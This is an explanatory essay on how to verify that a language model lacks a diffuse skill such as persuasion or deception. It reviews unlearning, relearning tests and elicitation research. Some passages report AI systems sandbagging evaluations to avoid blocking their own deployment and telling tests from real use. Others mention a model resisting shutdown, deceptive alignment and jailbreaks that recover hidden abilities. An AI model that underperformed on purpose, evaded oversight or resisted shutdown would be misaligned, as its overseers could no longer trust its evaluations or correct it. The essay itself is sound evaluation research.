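# Verifying that an AI model lacks a diffuse skill such as planning, deception or persuasion

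## What it means for a model to lack a skill

Developers of AI models sometimes need to show that a model cannot do something. Suppose one model used to give the founding year of a certain organisation but stopped after further training, and another used to persuade people in arguments but no longer does. In both cases, the developer would like to report that the knowledge or skill is gone.

The founding year has one right answer, and a tester can ask for it in a manageable number of ways: directly, in another language, as a multiple-choice question, or as a gap in a sentence. If none of them produces the year more often than guessing would, that is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't know it. To establish that a model lacks the skill of persuasion, the tester would have to show that it fails to persuade people on any of a great many subjects, with any audience, in a single message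 or a long conversation, and under whatever instructions a determined user might supply. A failure on one subject with one audience tells the tester little about the rest. Verifying the lack of a diffuse skill also matters more, since a developer may want to cite a model's inability to persuade, deceive or plan strategically as a reason for thinking it safe to release.

The models discussed here are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer sets these by training the model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. Most developers then train the model further, a step called fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, a person or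 a program scores them, and the training makes those with higher scores more likely.

Elicitation is any attempt to get the best performance a model is capable of, whether by prompting (such as rewording the instructions or adding worked examples), giving it tools such as a web browser, or training it further. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has specific knowledge or a specific ability. Developers normally use elicitation to check whether unlearning has worked.

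Here, a fact is a separate piece of information, such as a date, that nobody could work out from other facts of the same kind. A diffuse skill is an ability with many overlapping parts that no single question tests. A model uses it across many tasks and learns it from much of its training data. Persuasion, for example, requires understanding some of what the listener already believes, choosing examples, judging which objection to answer first, and using a suitable tone. A model also needs all of these abilities to tutor or to draft a letter of complaint.

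There is some evidence that models learn facts and skills from their training data in different ways. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced their answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions. Each factual answer depended mostly on its own set of documents, and the answer itself appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematics questions, it almost never appeared. A document that helped with one slope calculation tended to help with others, because it showed the procedure, and each document had less influence on the answer. The study covered mathematics, not persuasion,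 and found this sharing only within one type of problem at a time. But people argue and persuade in much of what they write, so it seems likely that the sources of persuasive skill are at least as scattered, and that no developer could list them.

### Ability and tendency

A model may be able to persuade but seldom do it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines capability as the ability to perform an act and propensity as the tendency to attempt it. A model can have either without the other. One model might try to prevent its own shutdown without access to the relevant commands, and another might deceive competently but only when instructed to.

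The difference shows up in how test scores behave. Psychologists often describe a test with a curve in which the chance of success depends on the gap between the subject's ability θ and the difficulty b of the question:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here a sets how steeply the curve climbs. More ability never lowers the chance of success. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that tendencies need a different curve, because too much of a tendency can hurt performance as much as too little. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely only when the tendency falls within a band. One of their examples is a model with strong communication skills and little inclination to manipulate, which would probably do badly at persuasion tasks. Its scores might look just like those of a model that communicates poorly.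 But a user may be able to shift a tendency with a line of instructions, so a claim that a model cannot persuade has to be based on its ability, not its tendencies.

### Reasons for a low score

Suppose the second model takes a persuasion test with several hundred people and persuades none of them. The skill may be missing, either because it never formed or because the developer removed it. The developer hopes this is the explanation, but there are at least four others.

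A model may fail a test of a skill it has because the prompt or the tools were poor. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which a tester would be unlikely to check. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) notes that language models did badly on several tasks in BIG-Bench, a well-known collection of tests, and that their scores rose sharply when other researchers had them reason step by step. Park, Okawa and colleagues also trained a toy image generator on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue ones, which it had never seen. For part of the training, the ordinary instruction failed to produce small blue circles, but direct changes to the model's internal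 activity succeeded. A tester who had only the ordinary instructions would have concluded during that period that the model lacked the ability.

Companies fine-tune their models to decline harmful requests, which may also stop a model from showing a skill it has. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives several reasons to think that this fine-tuning leaves the underlying abilities in place. It changes the weights little compared with the original training, the usual methods penalise large departures from the model's earlier behaviour, and a modest amount of further fine-tuning undoes it. Users can also get around it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written for that purpose.

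Unlearning can be similarly shallow. A method meant to delete an ability may lower the test score but leave the ability in the model, where ordinary prompts no longer elicit it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work in which jailbreaks recovered abilities that such methods had only hidden.

Finally, the model may be sandbagging, or strategically underperforming on the evaluation. Summerfield and colleagues describe one experiment in which researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. It got questions wrong that it answered readily under other instructions. In a second experiment, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. Its score fell, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. These experiments show that some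 models can sandbag, but not that they do so entirely unprompted, since the researchers supplied the instruction in the first and the motive in the second. The ability may also grow with general competence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports an experiment in which prompts told models to hit a set accuracy on a multiple-choice test, and the models that were better at following instructions and reasoning were more susceptible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

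Multiple-choice tests offer one possible check. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows it from clinical psychologists, who use it to catch patients faking a memory problem. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score at chance, about 25% with four options, so a score well below chance means that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when the small language models in that study were prompted to underperform, they drifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. Persuasion also has no answer key, so a dull argument could come from a model that lacks the skill or from one that is holding back.

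A skill is suppressed if the model has it but does not show it under the test conditions, whatever the cause. The tester has to distinguish a suppressed skill from an absent one.

### Succeeding when trying

It is easier to say what lacking a skill means after defining what it means to have one. Harding and Sharadin start with the view they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of conditions (a prompt, a sampling method, surrounding software). They consider this too generous. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model gives the correct answer without doing any addition.

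Their remedy is to add a conditional. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. More exactly, there must be some set of conditions in which, across a range of test questions, the model's output succeeds at the task whenever it is best explained as directed at the task. They call output that is best explained this way "trying", without attributing a will to the model. They also propose a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24 in an addition problem, but not when the tester changes something irrelevant, such as replacing "plus" with "the sum of". The tester then measures the success rate among only the outputs that count as attempts.

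This account handles refusals well. It excludes a refusal to write a persuasive essay instead of counting it as a bad essay. If nearly every response is excluded, the tester has learned very little about the model's ability, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution.

Harding and Sharadin's approach works less well for diffuse skills. Rewording an appeal can change how persuasive it is, so a tester can vary little without changing the task. They concede that some abilities, including translation, have this problem, and suggest that testers may have to look inside the model instead. A sandbagged essay is particularly difficult because, on their account, it is not an attempt at persuasion, but it may be impossible to distinguish from the outside from a weak model's honest attempt.

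The account also faces an old objection from the philosophy of action. If refusal training were so effective that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would want to say that the training had removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the model have some practically available action that would bring about the result.

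For a safety claim, it is probably simpler to define absence by what people can recover. A skill is absent if no effort short of teaching it anew would recover it from the model. If a few training examples get a model to produce hate speech again, it never lost the ability. If neither prompts nor light retraining can recover a skill, it is absent at that level of effort.

A claim that a model lacks a skill must specify how much effort went into eliciting it. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that some set of conditions exist in which the model shows the skill, so one good prompt can establish that a skill is present, but no number of failed prompts can establish that it is absent. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same point about their own definition, on which a model has a capability if it shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability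 itself. The prompt may ask a model to imitate a professional translator from French, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. They acknowledge that this definition leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out, which someone with a copy of the weights could exploit. So a tester who only writes prompts and a tester who retrains the model could reach opposite conclusions, and both could be correct for the effort they made.

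For this reason, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that doesn't describe how the capability was elicited is only a claim about a testing configuration. A proper claim that a model lacks a skill would specify the prompts, tools, number of attempts and amount of retraining, and ideally whose efforts these are meant to match. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers already requires elicitation that matches what potential misusers could do, such as fine-tuning and adding tools, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Harding and Sharadin suggest the computing power needed for fine-tuning as a natural measure of how hard a capability is to elicit. The claim also needs an upper limit on effort, because enough training would teach the skill to a model that never had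 it.

### How much a failed test proves

Once the effort is fixed, Bayes' rule gives the weight of a failure:

P(absent | fail) = P(fail | absent) × P(absent) / [P(fail | absent) × P(absent) + P(fail | present) × P(present)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the test the tester thinks it 50% likely that the model has the skill, and that a model without the skill would fail 95% of the time and otherwise pass by luck. How much a failure changes the tester's estimate then depends on the miss rate, which is how often a model that has the skill would fail anyway. If the miss rate is 10%, as it might be for a plain question about a founding year, a failure raises the probability that the skill is absent to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 90%. If the miss rate is 60%, which is plausible for one persuasion trial with one prompt, a failure raises that probability only to 0.475 / (0.475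 + 0.30), or about 61%.

The starting point matters too. A tester might begin at 90% for presence, perhaps because similar models all have the skill.

| Miss rate | Probability of absence after a failure, starting from 50% presence | Starting from 90% presence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 51% |
| 30% | 76% | 26% |
| 60% | 61% | 15% |
| 95% | 50% | 10% |

In the bottom row a model with the skill fails as often as one without it, and the test has taught the tester nothing.

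Poor prompts, refusals, shallow unlearning and sandbagging all raise the miss rate, and better elicitation lowers it. Repeating the same test helps less than one might expect, because a bad prompt that caused the first failure will probably cause the next twenty. Testers cannot estimate the miss rate from the failures alone, because they would already need to know whether the model had the skill. They have to estimate it using models that certainly have the skill but do not show it. Password-locked models, which researchers train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, can be used for this.

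## How the removal of a fact can be tested, and why the test fails for a skill

Failed prompts cannot show that unlearning has removed a fact, so *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposed a test that does not depend on finding the right prompt. The tester retrains the model on some of the facts that the developer tried to remove, and checks whether the others come back. Researchers were still using the test in 2026, and it is probably the best available for facts. It fails for skills because they cannot have a property that the test depends on.

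### What removal means

Deeb and Roger start from the idea that a fact could have been otherwise. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization, which happened in 1948 but could have happened in 1949. Suppose a developer trained the same model in both worlds, on documents that gave 1948 in one and 1949 in the other. The two models' weights would differ, and part of the difference would be predictable because each set encodes a different date. Removing the fact means removing that predictable part. The weights might still differ because of randomness in training, but nobody could use them to tell which world a model came from.

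Write Y for the correct answer, θ for the weights after training and U for the unlearning process. The process fully removes the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the year could be either of two equally likely ones, the uncertainty is one bit. Weights that encode the year contain that bit until it is completely removed, after which no examination of them, however skilled, can help determine the year.

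The definition covers only answers that are practically impossible to guess. A model that unlearned the WHO's founding date, for example, would still know from a rough idea of history that the WHO is not a million years old. No one can calculate the quantity for a real model, because that would take many training runs in worlds with different facts, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the information.

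### Retraining on some facts to recover others

The facts in the test have to be independent, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them, along with the rest of the training data, could not realistically work out the last. The tester divides the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and the developer applies the unlearning method to both. The tester then retrains the unlearned model on T, with the correct answers, and scores it on V.

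T might contain the year Pac-Man came out (1980), and V the year Juan Carlos I became king of Spain (1975). If the unlearning only made the model avoid questions about dates, training it on the Pac-Man question and hundreds like it should undo the avoidance, and the model should give the Spanish date again too. If the Spanish date is no longer in the weights, this training cannot restore it, because the date can't be inferred from the facts in T. So a high score on V after training means the unlearning hid the facts, and a score near chance suggests it removed them.

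The developer wants the unlearning method that holds up best against the strongest attack:

U* = argmin_U max_Attack E[Accuracy_V(Attack_T(U_{T∪V}(θ)))]

In the expression, the developer unlearns T and V together, and an attacker who has only T uses whichever attack recovers the most. The score is the average accuracy on V over random splits. Deeb and Roger used one attack, retraining on T, so a better attack might recover more.

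Their main model was the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. T held 628 questions and V held 157. Three of the four datasets covered facts the model had learned in its original training: the dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from the standard test MMLU, and hazardous biology and cybersecurity from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test. The fourth covered the random birth years of invented people, which Deeb and Roger first taught the model by fine-tuning.

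The researchers tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference runs training in reverse on the facts to forget while training normally on other text. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) disturbs the model's internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. The main results include only unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on material it should keep by at most 5%. The researchers used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and scoring, since a model that has lost a fact should fail in any format. They also retrained at six different learning rates and kept the best result, because weak retraining would make hidden facts look removed.

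They summarised the outcome as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after retraining

For facts from the original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, the model still did well on the "forgotten" dates after retraining. Complete removal would not bring the rate to zero, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 70%, the rate would still be about 36%.

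With the random birthdays, however, gradient difference and training on wrong answers left recovery rates below 35%, meaning the retrained models scored less than 35% on V. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a control model that had never seen the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. So these two methods seem to have removed the facts, although RMU did not. An earlier version of the paper reported that retraining recovered the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared with several different birthdays, and the result reversed once they replaced the duplicates.

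Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) suspect that fine-tuning adds facts only superficially, which makes them easy to remove. A developer who inserts facts to practise removing them would then overestimate how well the removal method works. *RepSelect* therefore avoids two popular benchmarks that insert facts this way and uses only content that its models had already learned.

### Newer methods that pass the test

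The 88% figure is for methods from 2024. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on Llama 3.1, again with 8 billion weights. The facts mostly stayed removed under their best combination of methods.

| Facts | Original model | RMU, after retraining | Best combination, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 57.6% | 54.6% | 31.6% |
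| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 49.8% | 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 64.3% | 30.9% |

Guessing would score about 25%. The model's general knowledge hardly suffered: its MMLU score went from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%.

The improvement came from an explanation of why the older methods failed. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found that making a small model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France also weakened its recall that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as much as its recall of the Paris fact. One way to make "Paris" a less likely answer is to damage the model's representation of the word "capital". Retraining on other capitals would then repair that representation and restore the model's recall of the Paris fact.

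Xiao and colleagues put this in terms of directions in the model's internal activity. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many texts share them. Older methods make most of their changes along those directions. Under simplifying assumptions, the fraction of a change that retraining reverses is

recovery along direction k ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ_k² T_r)

where σ_k² is how much the activity varies along that direction, T_r is the number of retraining steps and c is a positive constant. Retraining undoes changes along the common directions within a few steps and barely touches changes along the rare ones. The newer methods therefore restrict themselves to the rare ones.

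Retraining may repair a damaged concept rather than uncover a hidden fact. A reader of Roger's work suggested that cutting everything about the Harry Potter books out of a model might leave a hole of just the right shape, which a little retraining could fill. Roger (2024), replying under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, asked whether anyone should trust such a hole to keep the information from an attacker, or from a model trying to use it. That doubt seems right for a safety claim, because if retraining on 628 unrelated facts is enough to bring back the other 157, then the 157 were recoverable, whatever form they took in the weights.

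A low score after retraining is weaker evidence than a high one. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, practice on T might do nothing for V. They tested this with a difficult case. They taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them using only the second half. They also trained it to keep other people's birthdays, so it had to hide particular people's birthdays instead of the whole subject. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, against 82% on the others, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%. That is reassuring, though they say it's unclear how far the result carries over to more natural cases. A model can also appear to resist retraining because unlearning has badly damaged it in general. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) therefore measures damage to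 general material alongside the recovery of forgotten material.

### Practice on a skill carries over

If accuracy on V recovers after training on T, this shows that V was hidden only if T teaches nothing about V. Deeb and Roger give a version of this condition that a tester can check, which is that training on T should not raise accuracy on V in a model that has never learned T or V. Some of the original WMDP questions show a piece of code and ask which inputs would make it return a certain value. Practising on one of these questions helps with the others, because the method is the same. Deeb and Roger searched for typical phrases to find and remove such questions, and they removed near-duplicates as well. This left 785 of 3,260 questions in biology and cybersecurity, although they note that most of the discarded questions were probably harmless. They also say that their test does not cover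 capabilities such as coding, because it is hard to build a T and a V that don't overlap.

Persuasion shows the difficulty more clearly. Suppose a tester writes 200 persuasion tasks, such as getting a smoker to see a doctor or a town council to keep its library open, and puts half in T and half in V. Suppose also that one model could persuade people until its developer applied an unlearning method, and another never could. Both fail on V at first. The tester then trains each model on good answers to the tasks in T.

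A model can learn from the answer about the smoker to begin with something the listener already accepts, to address the likeliest objection early, and to ask for one small step instead of a major life change. These techniques also work on a town council, so the model that never had the skill will improve on V, perhaps a great deal. The unlearned model will improve too, so the tester cannot tell whether the training uncovered an old skill or taught a new one.

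Invented numbers can illustrate how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose that, before the test, hiding and removal are equally likely, and that retraining brings back whatever is hidden 90% of the time. A removed fact might appear to come back 5% of the time through lucky guesses, while retraining might teach a removed skill afresh 80% of the time.

| | Facts | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery if hidden | 90% | 90% |
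| Chance of recovery if removed | 5% | 80% |
| Probability of hiding, given recovery | 95% | 53% |
| Probability of removal, given no recovery | 90% | 67% |

For the skill, recovery raises the tester's estimate only from 50% to 53%. A lack of recovery is somewhat more informative, but it will be rare and may only mean that the training was poor.

The tester could try to choose tasks with less in common. T might be entirely about health and V entirely about local government, much as Deeb and Roger separated their MMLU questions by school subject. Facts about smoking would then no longer help with libraries, but the persuasive technique being tested would still carry over. Ruis and colleagues saw the same kind of sharing in the training data for mathematics. If two tasks had nothing in common that practice could improve, there would be little reason to call them exercises of one skill.

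The definition of removal is also hard to apply to a skill. It compares worlds in which the answer Y is different. A date could have been 1949 instead, but the ability to persuade people has no such alternative answer. Y could instead stand for whether the training data contained persuasive writing, but a model trained without any would also tutor and write letters and stories differently. An unlearning process that erased every trace of that difference would have to erase much of what the developer wants to keep.

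Sondej and colleagues have nonetheless run a test of this kind on two behaviours, abusive answers and sycophancy (flattering users and endorsing their views). These are tendencies, not skills, but the design is the same. The attacker retrains the model on one set of abusive answers, and the test scores it on another. With older removal methods, the abusive behaviour returned completely. With their own method, the probability of each fragment of an abusive answer was still about 13% below that of the original model. The comparison ranks the methods fairly, because every model gets the same retraining. It can't show how much of the returning behaviour had survived removal, since retraining on 371 abusive answers would probably teach abuse even to a model that had never produced any.

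*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports that one unlearned model gave deceptive answers to about 3% of unseen questions after retraining on ten examples, and to 88% after twenty-five. It looks as though the deceptive behavior was still present after unlearning, but confirming this would require training a model with no history of deception on the same twenty-five examples for comparison.

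### Can a skill be broken down into facts?

Roger thinks the line between skills and facts is less sharp than this suggests. Writing Python code requires knowing Python's syntax. Writing recursive functions, which call themselves, requires knowing certain patterns that current models could not work out from scratch. A developer could in principle make a model unlearn both in the same way as a date. Roger believes the same approach would work for the information behind most skills.

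This claim is about removal and does not by itself provide a test, as Deeb and Roger's remark about coding shows. But it suggests an indirect test for skills that depend on some piece of information that behaves like a fact. A tester could verify that the information is gone and infer that the skill is gone too.

The inference is fairly good for Python. Python uses indentation to mark which lines belong together, where many other languages use braces. The language's designers chose this convention, and a model that had never seen it couldn't work it out through general intelligence. A model that has lost enough conventions like this can't write working code, and it has no substitute for them. The inference holds only if the skill requires the missing information and the model can't work that information out.

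Persuasion satisfies neither condition very well. Roger lists known persuasion strategies among the information that developers should remove from most models, and a tester could check whether a model still recognises one, such as asking for a small favour before a large one. But many people use that technique without having heard of it. A model that lost it could use another, or work it out again from what it knows about how people behave. To rule out persuasion this way, a developer would have to remove general knowledge of people, which the model needs for nearly everything else.

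Roger's proposals for deception are more specific. A developer would remove the idea of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only so that its developers will trust it, and the reasons a model might have for doing this. They would also remove most facts about the model's situation, such as who runs the laboratory, because a model that doesn't know what its overseers can see will find it harder to deceive them. Many of these are separate facts, so the test with T and V could probably verify their removal.

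That would still leave ordinary deception, which requires a sense of what the listener believes and a false story that fits those beliefs. A model uses the same abilities to write a detective novel or to find the mistake in a pupil's reasoning. Roger concedes that information removal cannot stop a model from putting permitted knowledge to a forbidden use. His example is a model that should help students with hacking exercises but not criminals with real attacks.

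Roger also makes an exception for missing information that a model works out for itself or reads in the prompt. Roger expects that, given enough time to think, models could probably rediscover both persuasion strategies and the ways a misaligned AI might gain power. The argument for removing this information anyway is that the model would have to rediscover it in its written reasoning, where people monitoring that reasoning could notice. Roger adds that this exception will grow as models become more capable.

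The exception covers most of planning, because planning means working out steps that nobody has supplied. Removing published descriptions of how an AI might seize power would make it harder for a model to plan to do so, but the model could still break a goal into parts and anticipate obstacles. A developer who wants an assistant that can manage a long project needs it to keep those abilities. Applied to planning and deception, Roger's approach could therefore support the claim that a model lacks certain listed information, but it gives little support to the claim that the model cannot plan or deceive.

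### Independence can fail for facts too

Tests for the removal of a fact cannot assume that facts are independent either. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, checked this assumption using TOFU, a widely used benchmark about 200 invented authors. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author, 2,000 in all, and chose a small model, Phi-1.5, that was released before TOFU and so could not have been trained on the answers. Training it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on others it had not seen.

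Facts about one invented author should reveal nothing about another, so Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to accidental patterns in the questions. Because there are ten questions per author, some of the gain could also come from authors who appear on both sides of the split, unless each author's questions were kept on one side. Either way, a tester who saw the same gain in an unlearned model would have wrongly concluded that the facts were hidden rather than removed.

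Sondej and Yang found one such pattern in WMDP. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised a model's accuracy, compared with 14% of the 7 on which it did not. The samples are small, but they suggest that some of the apparent recovery came from learning to pick the longest answer. This is a small example of the problem with skills, because doing well on multiple-choice tests is itself a skill, and practice on T improves it.

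Feng and colleagues also argue that a prompt can bring information in. Their target is an attack by Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Łucki and colleagues used an automatic search to find a string of 100 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) which, placed before a question, made an unlearned model answer correctly. It raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 29.9% to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues compare what such a string could hold with what the recovered answers would require. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can carry

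100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Specifying the right option out of four takes 2 bits, so to answer about 55% of 1,300 questions takes

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

The prompt has room for all the answers, so in principle the model need not have known any of them. That probably isn't what happened, because Łucki and colleagues tuned the string on only six questions, and the search had little opportunity to pick up the answers to the other thousand or more. The second sum also counts correct guesses as if each one required information.

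A more direct experiment also allows two readings. Feng and colleagues overtrained a copy of a small Llama model on the biology questions themselves, then used that copy and seven of the questions to find a prompt string. When they gave the string to the original model, which had undergone neither overtraining nor unlearning, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that the string supplied new knowledge. But the string may instead have helped the small model use what it already knew, which is what good elicitation does.

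They also found that recovery can depend on how the model gives its answer. With the string from Łucki and colleagues, the unlearned model was right 53.9% of the time when it picked a letter, but only 26.3% of the time when it had to write the answer out.

### Retraining that teaches as little as possible

Feng and colleagues propose a principle of minimal information injection, under which an evaluation should put as little new information into the model as it can. They recommend that testers measure how much they put in, even roughly, and that attackers work within a fixed "injection budget". This seems the right aim when testing for a skill. If testers could undo the hiding without teaching the skill, recovering it would again be evidence that it had been hidden rather than removed.

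Very little retraining is sometimes enough to bring back facts that unlearning seemed to remove. Łucki and colleagues took a model whose score on the biology questions had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. They trained it on ten general biology examples, chosen not to overlap with the hazardous material, and its score rose to 61.6%. Ten such examples could hardly have taught the answers to hundreds of specialised questions. (Feng and colleagues report this result as 62.4% after five unrelated examples, but the five examples behind that figure came from the hazardous material itself.) Łucki and colleagues also recovered the full score without any training, by cancelling certain directions in the model's internal activity.

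A tester could apply the idea to persuasion by retraining the unlearned model on a few texts unrelated to persuasion. If the skill returned, the unlearning had only suppressed it, since those texts would not have taught it.

If the skill did not return, the tester would have learned much less. Retraining on ten unrelated examples brought a model unlearned by another method, negative preference optimisation, back to only 52.7%. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares different kinds of retraining data on TOFU and finds that a model can look robust when the attacker has only unrelated data, yet return most of the forgotten content once the attacker also has examples of it. Retraining that adds little information is therefore good at exposing shallow hiding, but if nothing returns, that is weak evidence that the content is gone. Better evidence requires stronger retraining, which for a skill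 means training on examples of the skill, and those examples would themselves teach it to the model.

Retraining can itself teach a skill, so a test can account for this by comparing the model with one that never had the skill. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model that had once had a capability to behave just like one that had never encountered it. When researchers retrained the models, the first still regained the capability faster than the second learned it.

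## Telling a skill that training revealed from one that training taught

Suppose a model fails a persuasion test, a tester fine-tunes it on forty good appeals, and it then passes. The training may have revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent skill and a model without it can start from the same score, and both can improve with training. A developer who had said the model lacked the skill was wrong if the training revealed it, but may have been right if the training taught it. If the skill was already there, anyone else with forty good appeals could reveal it too.

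Some recent research looks at how much a model has to learn before it improves, because testers can't avoid this problem by choosing independent items, as they do for facts. A model that already has a skill should need little more than a hint about when to use it, while one that lacks the skill has to learn all of it from the training data.

### Counting what a model learns

A language model gives each possible answer to a question a probability. Its loss on the question is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is 1 bit if p was 50%, 3 bits if it was 12.5%, and about 0.1 bits if it was 93%. The loss is also a code length, meaning the number of bits needed to send the correct answer using a code based on the model's probabilities.

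Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions, and they both train their copies on it in the same way. The copies have improved a little, so the second answer will probably take fewer bits. By the end, Alice has sent a number of bits equal to the sum of the losses, each measured just before the model trained on that answer. Bob has a copy of her trained model, although she never sent him any weights.

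Not all of those bits taught the model something. Even the final model can't predict every answer perfectly, so a fresh set of answers would still cost something to send. Excess description length (EDL) subtracts that cost:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on item i before the model trains on it, n is the number of items, and L_test is the final model's average loss on new items. EDL estimates how much the model learned from the training data that also helps it on new items. If the tester shuffles the answers at random, the model may memorise them, but that won't help it on new items, so EDL stays near zero.

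Take two models that each train on ten items and finish with a test loss of 0.1 bits:

| Loss before each item (bits) | Sum of losses | Minus 10 × 0.1 | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, then 0.1 nine times | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The models start and finish at the same loss, so a tester who looked only at those losses could not tell them apart. But the first model got all of its improvement from one item. A single item can't usually contain a whole skill, so this one probably showed the model which of its existing abilities to use. The second model was still learning from the ninth item, as we would expect if it was acquiring the skill piece by piece.

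EDL also depends on how the tester trains the model. With a learning rate ten times lower, the first model's loss might fall slowly too, and its EDL would rise. Donoway and colleagues therefore advise using the same training method for every model in a comparison. This matters for a claim of absence because a developer could make a latent skill look absent just by training the model badly.

### When a quick improvement is misleading

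A single example can resolve several bits of uncertainty, even if its answer is just "yes" or "no". If a learner is considering eight equally likely rules and an example fits only one of them, that example resolves log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Donoway and colleagues use this to explain why revealing a skill takes so little data. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one worked example shows which kind of reply the user wants.

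A steep fall in loss during training does not prove that a model already had a skill, because a model without the skill may know enough to learn it from one example. For instance, a model that understands people well may learn the technique of asking for a small favour before a large one after seeing it used once.

Learning the answer format can look like a revealed skill too. If every training answer begins "The answer is", a model that leaves out those words will have a high loss at first. The loss will drop within a few items as the model learns the phrase, whether or not it can work out the answer. Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring the loss only on the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

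It also helps to repeat the training with datasets of different sizes. In one of their simplified models, a skill has K equally common parts, each example shows one part, and knowing a part saves Δ bits on every later item that uses it. The expected EDL per example is then

EDL / n ≈ (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With ten parts worth one bit each, this is 0.18 bits per example for a dataset of 5 examples, 0.30 for 18 and 0.10 for 100. It rises while added examples still contain new parts and falls once they become repetitive. If the model already has the parts, EDL per example should fall from the start. An initial rise therefore suggests that training taught the skill, although learning the format can hide the rise in small datasets.

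### What happens in real models

Donoway and colleagues summarise companion experiments on arithmetic and reasoning that used Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion weights), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B, which was trained on simple children's stories. As the amount of training data grew, EDL per token fell steadily when training revealed a skill, but rose at first when training taught one.

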